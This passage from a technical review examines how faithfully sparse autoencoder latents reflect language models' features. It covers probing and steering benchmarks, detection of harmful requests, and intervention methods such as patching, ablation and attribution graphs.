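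Song and colleagues support this with a theorem like the recovery theorems discussed earlier. It shows that, under strict conditions, two TopK SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly must have the same latents, apart from order and scale. The theorem relies on a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active at a time. For 16,384 latents with just two active, that is about $3.6\times10^{16}$ examples, far more than the 500 million tokens they trained on. The theorem therefore does not explain the consistency of real SAEs, which is an experimental finding.

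Some researchers reply that exploratory work doesn't need stable latents, and that circuits matter more than their individual units. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but they want stricter evidence for claims about causes or safety. They also point out that a circuit is hard to check if its latents change with the seed.

Latents can be good even when consistency between runs is low. In one synthetic test, an SAE had 160 latents for 80 features. The true features all had close matches among the latents, with a score of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Because each SAE had twice as many latents as there were features, it had several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs ended up with different ones.

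High consistency can also mislead. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, but that alone does not make them the model's features. Known faults of SAEs can recur too. Where absorption lowers the training loss, it does so for every seed, so a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on the word "short" could appear in run after run. The "coff" latent that Ronge and colleagues examined might also recur in every SAE, and the same labelling pipeline, given similar texts, might wrongly label it "references to coffee" each time.

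## Comparisons with supervised probes and steering vectors

If an SAE's latents match the concepts that a language model uses, they should help with tasks that need those concepts, such as detecting harmful requests or making the model write about a chosen topic. Researchers can test this without a list of the model's true features, because the tasks have their own right answers. But a good score means little if a simpler method does as well with the same labelled examples. The usual baseline for detection is a linear probe on the raw activations, while steering is usually compared with a difference-in-means vector, fine-tuning or a prompt.

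When labels are plentiful, there is little reason to expect probes on SAE latents to outperform probes on the original activations, because the SAE loses some of the information in the activations. Latents might help when labels are few or misleading. A logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B's activations has to fit 3,584 weights, and some of them will fit coincidental patterns in the training examples. A regression on 16 latents has only 16 weights, so it is less likely to fit such patterns if each latent stands for a real concept. The researcher still has to choose those 16 from thousands, and can choose the wrong ones.

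### 113 detection tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. They trained k-sparse probes, like those in SAEBench, on 16 or 128 SAE latents, and five ordinary classifiers, from logistic regression to a small neural network, on the raw activations for the same examples. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

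With 113 tasks and many SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the ordinary methods on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The score can fall because the method that does best on validation data may do worse on test data.

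They then tested harder settings, with as few as two training examples, one class as rare as 5%, or up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. On eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was active on the English phrase but not the French one.

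Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. So they trained a probe that can draw on the whole text:

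$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation of token $t$. Both $q$, which determines how much each token counts, and $v$, which determines what the probe reads from it, are learned in training. When this baseline was included, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The drop comes from only about half a dozen datasets but removed more than half of the SAE's apparent advantage.

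Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, though the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says that some future kind of SAE may still prove useful, but distinguishes this from the belief that current ones are good.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task closer to safety work, using probes to detect whether a user is asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. Some of their harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The test set came from different sources than the training set and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that the training set lacked.

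An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had been trained mostly on ordinary text, so the researchers trained them further on chat conversations, which closed about half of the gap. Because of these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

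The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because their latents had helped to clean the data. The latents showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with a bracket. Without the cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the formatting.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

These results are evidence against using SAE latents as detectors. Their implications for mechanistic faithfulness are less clear.

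In the DeepMind experiment, a jailbreak prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied with it. Suppose the model has no feature for harmful intent as people define it, but does have one for requests it will refuse. An SAE latent that matched this feature exactly would agree with the labels on plain requests and disagree on successful jailbreaks. A linear probe, which is trained on the labels, could combine several other features to follow the human definition. The SAE would then do worse than the probe because it represented the model's own features accurately. Smith and colleagues accept that something like this is possible, but also that the SAE may have failed to learn a concept the model does have.

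In an exchange about the post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks said he expects that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a question about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse SAE probe would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts.

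The DeepMind team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations. This result is harder to explain away because the method involves no choice of latents. The SAE had lost information that the task needed, whatever its latents represent.

Marks thinks it is fairer to test what people can do by reading the latents. In SHIFT, for example, a person removes the gender latents from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, without using the gender labels that an ordinary probe would need. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, and still expects the approach to matter where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted concept.

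### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering. Its concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. There were 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it.

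To test steering, they had the model answer ordinary instructions while they added the concept's vector to its activations. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. The table shows the averages over the four layers.

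| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
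| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection disappears when the researcher uses the training examples to choose a latent, which suggests that the deficit came as much from the labels as from the latents. Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. However, a classifier that only counts words does about as well as the best latent when it uses the same examples.

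Choosing the latent this way did not improve steering at all. Good detection did not guarantee good steering for other methods either, since the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. An answer that scores above zero on all three criteria gets an overall score of at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its steered answers scored zero on at least one criterion. Difference-in-means did better, but at least 76% of its answers failed in the same way. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction per concept and did much better than either, so steering with one direction does not explain the poor results.

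### Choosing latents that steer

A latent can be active on texts about a concept but have little effect on what the model writes. To pick out latents with a clear effect, Arad and colleagues (2025) proposed an *output score*, which measures how much strengthening a latent raises the probability and rank of the tokens its direction promotes. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed another measure, the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score was 0.133 for all latents, 0.233 for those selected by output score and 0.328 for those selected by change in confidence.

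These gains arise partly because selection removes the latents that steer badly, and their concepts, from the average. Selection helps someone who wants to know which latents work, but not someone who needs to steer towards a concept that was dropped. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which somewhat inflates the final scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, latents in Gemma-2-9B steered about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

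That is much better than AxBench suggested, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the old labels, so the new concepts were probably easier, and LoRA might have improved on them as well. More tellingly, the latents made the model write about their tags nearly as reliably as prompts did, and dropping the output score from the selection made little difference. Latents chosen for when they are active therefore had the expected effect on the output, at least for these common topics. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and recommend it more for checking labels than for use in products.

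### Steering the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the answers' relevance to the question.

On Llama-3.1-8B, difference-in-means vectors averaged 84.5, compared with 80.1 for a method that changes individual neurons and 67.7 for an English instruction to use the language. The SAE version of difference-in-means averaged 42.3, ranging from 6.1 for Tibetan to 85.4 for Chinese.

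The SAE version did not select a few language latents. It took the difference between the average latent values for two languages, $\Delta_z$, and added the decoded result to the activation. Since decoding is linear, we can write out what this adds. If $\Delta_x$ is the ordinary difference-in-means vector and $\Delta_e$ is the difference between the SAE's average errors on the two languages, then

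$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta_z=\Delta_x-\Delta_e$$

A perfect SAE would give the same steering vector as the ordinary method. The SAE version can therefore differ only in direction, because of what the SAE fails to capture, and in the length and location of the change. The difference in direction may well matter, since *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the SAEs were trained on too little text in some languages.

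The other differences come from the setup of the comparison, not from the SAE itself. Public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, while the researchers could try the ordinary vector at every layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the best settings used layer 20 for the ordinary vector and layer 25 for the SAE, so the 42-point gap does not isolate the SAE's effect. They list a strength of 5 for both, whereas the benchmark's discussion gives 15 as best for the SAE. Even at the same strength, the two methods would not necessarily make equal changes, because one scales its vector to a fixed length before decoding and the other scales the vector it adds.

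### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Many people choose an SAE by its interpretability score and then use it for steering. To test whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well descriptions of its latents predicted when those latents were active, and its steering by applying AxBench's method to 100 of its latents.

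They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and was not clear at high L0. Selecting the latents with the largest effect on the model's confidence reduced the overall correlation to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Noise in the steering scores would weaken any correlation, so the true one may be somewhat stronger. But an interpretability score is clearly a poor way to choose an SAE for steering, because it measures when latents are active, while steering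 depends on how they affect the output.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

In all these comparisons, the researcher names a concept first and then tries to detect it or steer with it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have the least to offer on such tasks. Researchers can also use an SAE to discover concepts, by searching its latents for those that meet some condition, which they can't do with a supervised probe.

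Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues for finding out what predicts an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. An SAE turns the embedding of each text into a short list of active latents.
2. A statistical model picks the few latents that best predict the outcome.
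3. A language model compares texts that activate each chosen latent with texts that don't, and describes the difference.

Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences, direct prompting of a language model, or the same procedure without the SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. This is better evidence than a list of interesting latents because the method was compared with simpler ones.

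The same approach has revealed patterns that people might not have thought to test for. In data that companies use to train models on human preferences, it revealed that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability. It also showed that the larger of two OLMo2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

Searching thousands of latents also produces false leads. If 10,000 latents were unrelated to clicks, about 500 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues that researchers who generate hypotheses at large scale should test them at an equally large scale. A real correlation can mislead too. For example, headlines about cats may get more clicks only because a popular website publishes most of them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation*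 lets the researcher specify such factors, so that the second step looks for latents that predict the outcome after accounting for those factors.

It is less clear that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find problems in two datasets, but logistic regression on the raw activations led to both discoveries as well. The first dataset was CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences did not match many of the labels. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. In the other dataset, a latent that responded to punctuation revealed that texts written by AI tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. The SAE was more convenient because its latents already had descriptions, and it can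 separate several causes that a single probe would mix together. In the exchange with Marks, another commenter compared SAEs to clustering and doubted that they generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model's activations and no expensive training.

Latents need not be faithful to the model's computation to help researchers study which headlines get clicks. Once a latent has suggested a concept, people or a language model can label the headlines for that concept and check whether it predicts clicks, without using the latent again. An unreliable latent therefore does less harm in discovery than in detection. To learn how a language model plans a rhyme or adds two numbers, however, researchers have to change the latent inside the model and see whether the computation changes as predicted.

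## Interventions: does the model compute with the extracted feature?

To test mechanistic faithfulness, researchers change a latent inside the model and see whether the output changes as predicted. *Ablation* sets the latent to zero, *patching* sets it to the value it has on another input, and *steering* sets it to a value the researcher chooses. Suppose an SAE has a latent labelled "plural subject", and the model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the table". If the model uses the latent for this choice, ablating it should make "are" less likely. Patching in its value from "The key on the table" should make "is" more likely.

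However, even an edit that works perfectly may act by a route that the model does not normally use.

### Keeping the SAE's error

Let $D$ be the decoder matrix, $b$ its bias, and $e$ the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The activation is then $h=b+Dz+e$. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changes the latents from $z$ to $z'$ and keeps $e$:

$$h'=b+Dz'+e=h+D(z'-z)$$

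If the edit keeps the reconstruction error $e$, setting $z'=z$ changes nothing in the model. If a researcher inserts only $b+Dz'$, this also deletes $e$, so the measured effect combines the effect of the edit with the damage from reconstruction.

For example, an SAE might reconstruct the activation $(3,1)$ with one active latent, whose direction is $(1,0)$ and whose value is 3, leaving an error of $(0,1)$. If the model's output is the first number plus twice the second, the original output is 5. Ablating the latent and keeping the error gives $(0,1)$ and an output of 2, so the latent contributes 3. Inserting the edited reconstruction without the error gives $(0,0)$ and an output of 0. The output falls by 5, but 2 of that comes from the missing error.

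Comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, $(3,0)$, would give the correct answer of 3 here, but only because the output is a sum. If the output were the product of the two numbers, it would be 3 for the original activation and 0 for the unedited reconstruction, so ablating the latent would seem to do nothing even though the model depends on it completely.

Keeping the error has a drawback too, because the error may contain some of the feature. An SAE that shrinks a feature of strength 1 to a latent value of 0.9 leaves the other 0.1 in the error, where ablation does not remove it. The experiment then understates how much the model relies on the feature.

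### Deletion and insertion scores

A concept is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if adding it is enough to produce the output. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured both for image classifiers. For the *concept deletion score*, they removed concepts from the classifier's internal representation, most important first, and recorded the accuracy after each step. The score is the area above the accuracy curve. If removing four concepts one at a time lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, 20%, 10% and then 0%, the area under the curve is 0.325 and the score is 0.675. For the *concept insertion score*, they started from a blank representation and measured how quickly accuracy recovered as they added the concepts back.

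The insertion and deletion scores can disagree. If a classifier can recognise a rabbit by either its fur or its ears, inserting the fur is enough to make it predict "rabbit", but deleting the fur doesn't change the prediction while the ears remain. If the classifier needs both, deleting the fur changes the prediction, but inserting the fur alone isn't enough to produce it.

Bhusal and colleagues compared three ways of extracting concepts from the classifier ResNet-34 on ImageNet photographs. The method with the lowest reconstruction error, ICE, had the lowest deletion score, 0.48. Their own method, FACE, had the highest reconstruction error but a deletion score of 0.89. FACE had an advantage because its training also rewards concepts that preserve the classifier's predictions. All three had insertion scores above 0.9, so insertion hardly distinguished between them. Insertion also starts from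 a blank representation, which is unlike anything the network normally processes, so it may test behaviour that never occurs in practice. None of the methods was an SAE, but the same tests apply to SAE latents.

### A patch that works by an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a tiny network in which a patch produces the right output by a route the network does not normally use. Given an input $x$, its three hidden units are $u=x$, $v=0$ and $w=x$, and its output is $2v+w$, which equals $x$. The output comes entirely from $w$. The unit $u$ tracks the input but does not affect the output, and $v$ is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

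Now run the network on $x=-1$ and patch in values from a run on $x=1$. The values of $(u,v)$ are $(-1,0)$ in the run to be changed and $(1,0)$ in the other. Along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, these points have the coordinates $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, which differ by $\sqrt2$. Patching along this direction therefore gives

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The output becomes $2\cdot1-1=1$, just as if the direction stored $x$. But $w$ is still −1. The patch has used the difference in $u$ to change $v$, which the network never does by itself. Other patches reveal the problem:

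| Patched from the run on $x=1$ | $(u,v,w)$ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $u$ alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $v$ alone | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Both $u$ and $v$ in full | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in $u$ and $v$ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| $w$ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave the milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name was the first or second name mentioned, and heads in later layers use this signal to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

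Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP so that patching in its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would switch the model's answer. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities). A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

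| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that cannot affect the MLP's output. Many such directions exist because the MLP projects 3,072 neurons down to 768 numbers, which loses at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity. For the residual stream direction, the disconnected part is whatever the three main name-selecting heads do not use to compute where they attend. Removing this part made little difference, which is good evidence that the model uses the residual stream direction.

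SAE latents are less prone to this error than directions trained to change the model's output, because ordinary SAE training doesn't use that output. But a researcher who searches thousands of latents for the ones that steer best may select some that change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream safer than patches inside an MLP because everything the model adds at that token passes through the residual stream.

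### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the GPT-2 experiment in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and got similar results, but they rejected the word "illusion". They think such directions are a real part of how a network represents information. They also count the MLP patch as a failure to find any relevant structure, because it switched the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the model's preference by almost half is significant, because a single component rarely decides an answer alone.

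Wu and colleagues mainly object that removing the disconnected part can make a faithful direction look unfaithful. In the tiny network, the output depends only on the component of $(u,v,w)$ along $(0,2,1)$. Projecting $w$'s direction onto this line gives $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and patching with that shortened vector produces only 20% of the original effect, so even the unit that carries the answer would fail this test.

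The 20% depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then has its full effect. Rescaling also turns the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ into this same vector, so that direction passes too. In the tiny network, the test therefore cannot separate the two directions however the vector is scaled. Patching $u$ and $v$ in full does separate them. The corresponding result in GPT-2 is the −8% for the whole MLP activation. That MLP was not passing on the position of the names, unless two opposite effects inside it cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think unlikely.

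### When ablation misses a feature

The opposite error is to conclude that a model does not use a feature because ablating it changes nothing. Suppose a feature has the strength $p=1$ and the output is

$$p+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p)$$

Normally the output is $1+0$, all of it from the feature. When $p$ is ablated, the second term replaces the first and the output is $0+1$, so the experiment finds no effect. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who found such backup behaviour in language models, where normally inactive components become active after an ablation. GPT-2 has backup attention heads for the task with the two names.

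Ablation can also miss a feature when two routes run in parallel, or when absorption has spread a concept over several latents.

To correct for this, researchers can ablate all the suspected carriers together, or hold the later components at their original values to measure the latent's direct effect. In the formula above, holding the second term at 0 while removing $p$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both methods require some idea of where the backup is, so a null result is weak evidence that a feature is unused.

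### Sparse feature circuits

Testing latents one at a time does not show how they work together. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the network of latents that affects a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Earlier circuits consisted of attention heads or neurons, which often have several unrelated roles. A sparse feature circuit also includes nodes for the SAEs' errors, so it shows where a behaviour depends on something the SAEs did not capture.

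Ablating every latent in turn would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. If $m$ measures the behaviour, for example the model's preference for "are" over "is", the estimated effect of changing a latent from $z$ to $z'$ is

$$(z'-z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

A gradient estimate treats the rest of the model as linear. If the latent matters only once it passes a threshold, the estimate can be far off. Gradients are therefore useful for choosing which latents and links to test, and Lamsiyah and colleagues say researchers should then confirm those by intervention. They count the experiments on verb agreement as evidence of a mechanism within the setting tested.

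The SHIFT method for removing unwanted latents comes from the same work. Marks and colleagues also automatically found thousands of circuits for behaviours that no person had chosen beforehand. This shows that the search can run at scale, but not that each circuit is a correct explanation.

### How attribution graphs are made

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to build graphs of how a model answers a single prompt. In their *cross-layer transcoder*, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model, with up to 10 million latents, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million.

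Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's top next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

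They therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt, which keeps the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. As Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, it also adds the reconstruction error back so that the MLP outputs are the original ones. The local replacement model matches the original output exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the latents are right.

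The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from one latent to another has a strength equal to the source latent's value times a weight, and the strengths of the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold is applied. An error node holds the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. It has edges out but none in, so an explanation that leads back to an error node stops there.

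A graph's *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through latents to the prompt's tokens instead of to errors. Suppose 70% of the influence on an output comes from one latent and 30% from errors. If 80% of that latent's input comes from tokens and the rest from errors, the score is $0.7\times0.8=56\%$. A more lenient *completeness score* gives credit for each step that is partly explained. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

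None of these figures fully covers attention. The graph includes the information that attention moves between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly through attention patterns.

### Testing the graphs

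Since the replacement model might work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing latents in the original model. They manually grouped latents with similar roles and usually set each group to the negative of its normal value.

For a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, the graph had one path from the word "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the answer "basketball" but had less effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

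For $36+59$, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself would give a last digit of 8. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

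The effects mostly went in the direction the graphs predicted, but the test setup somewhat favoured the graphs. In the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers for each group that suppressed the answer most. They also held attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the tests could not reveal mistakes caused by leaving attention out of the graph.

### Matching outputs by a different computation

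A transcoder can reproduce every MLP output and still misrepresent how the model computes it. For example, a model might need two layers to get from Dallas to Austin. The layer 1 MLP reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", and the layer 2 MLP reads "Texas" and writes "Austin".

A faithful transcoder would have one latent for each step, from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin". But a cross-layer transcoder can use a single latent in layer 1 that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas" to the first MLP's output and "Austin" to the second's. Both outputs are exactly right, so the error nodes are zero. The resulting graph shows "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin", with "Texas" as a by-product. Replacing "Texas" with "California" between the two layers would expose the mistake, because the original model would then answer "Sacramento" while the transcoder would still give "Austin".

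The training loss can favour the shortcut because the sparsity penalty can be smaller for one latent than for two. In Ameisen and colleagues' loss, the penalty on a latent with value $a$ is proportional to $\tanh(c\,\|W\|\,a)$, where $W$ is the latent's decoder vectors concatenated and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $a$, $c$ and the length of each decoder vector are all 1. For two separate latents with one decoder vector each, the tanh terms add up to $2\tanh(1)\approx1.52$. A single latent with two decoder vectors has $\|W\|=\sqrt2$, so its term is only $\tanh(\sqrt2)\approx0.89$.

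Writing to several layers also has a legitimate use, since it greatly simplifies the graphs. However, it is hard to distinguish layers that build up the same feature from layers that carry out successive steps. A per-layer transcoder cannot skip a layer in this way, but if two cues always occur together in the training text, it can still use one while the MLP uses the other.

Ameisen and colleagues accept that two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model's response to perturbations matches the original model's. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since built their own versions of the method, and the first release of one public library, Circuit Tracer, used per-layer transcoders. Comparing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same prompt could show which steps depend on the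 choice of transcoder, although agreement would not prove that the model takes those steps.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) starts from the model's weights instead of its activity on texts. Liu and Deng compare each latent's encoder direction with the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens should activate it. They use the latent's decoder direction to see which output tokens it should promote, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' VocabProj. They also multiply the decoder direction by the next layer's attention weights to predict whether the latent will change what a token attends to or how much attention that token receives.

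Liu and Deng called a latent *semantic* if it was tied to a narrow set of related tokens, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "cold". On average, about a quarter of the latents in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were semantic on the output side, with more in early and late layers than in the middle. The share depends on cut-offs that they set by inspection. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents in early layers were tied to input tokens and those in late layers to output tokens. The input and output patterns in the Gemma models look alike because these models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output.

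Liu and Deng ablated latents on the texts that activated them most. They compared each semantic latent with a non-semantic one active at the same position, with a decoder direction of matched length. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic latent changed the score of its main token more than removing the comparison latent did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents. Ablating latents that the weights linked to attention also changed attention far more than ablating their comparison latents did.

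These results show that the weights predict some direct effects well. They are weaker evidence that the latents are the model's own features, because any vector that points towards a token's output weights will raise that token's score. Latents that fail the test may still have a clear meaning. For example, a latent for legal language might slightly raise the scores of hundreds of words.

An analysis of weights can also find connections that never matter. Ameisen and colleagues examined a latent that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections were to apparently unrelated latents. Millions of latents share the same residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. Accounting for how often latents are active together gave a more sensible list, but this again requires data. Liu and Deng's attention measure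 has the same weakness because it compares all pairs of latents, including some that may never occur in the same text.

### Controls for a causal claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a latent has a role in the model's computation. Stronger evidence requires ruling out other explanations, and each control deals with a different one:

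| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Run the edit without changing the latent | Whether the procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Make equally large changes in other directions | Whether any change of that size would have the same effect |
| Use latent values from real inputs | Whether the effect needs values the model never reaches |
| Measure unrelated outputs | Whether the edit causes general damage |
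| Patch the whole component | Whether the component normally carries the information |
| Ablate possible backups together | Whether a null result hides a feature the model uses |
| Measure the latents in between | Whether the effect follows the proposed route |

The second control is stricter if it uses another latent active on the same token, as in Liu and Deng's experiment, rather than a random vector, which may have little effect on the model. Researchers should also choose the latent, layer and intervention strength on one set of prompts and test them on another. Otherwise, some of the measured effect may come from picking the best of many attempts.

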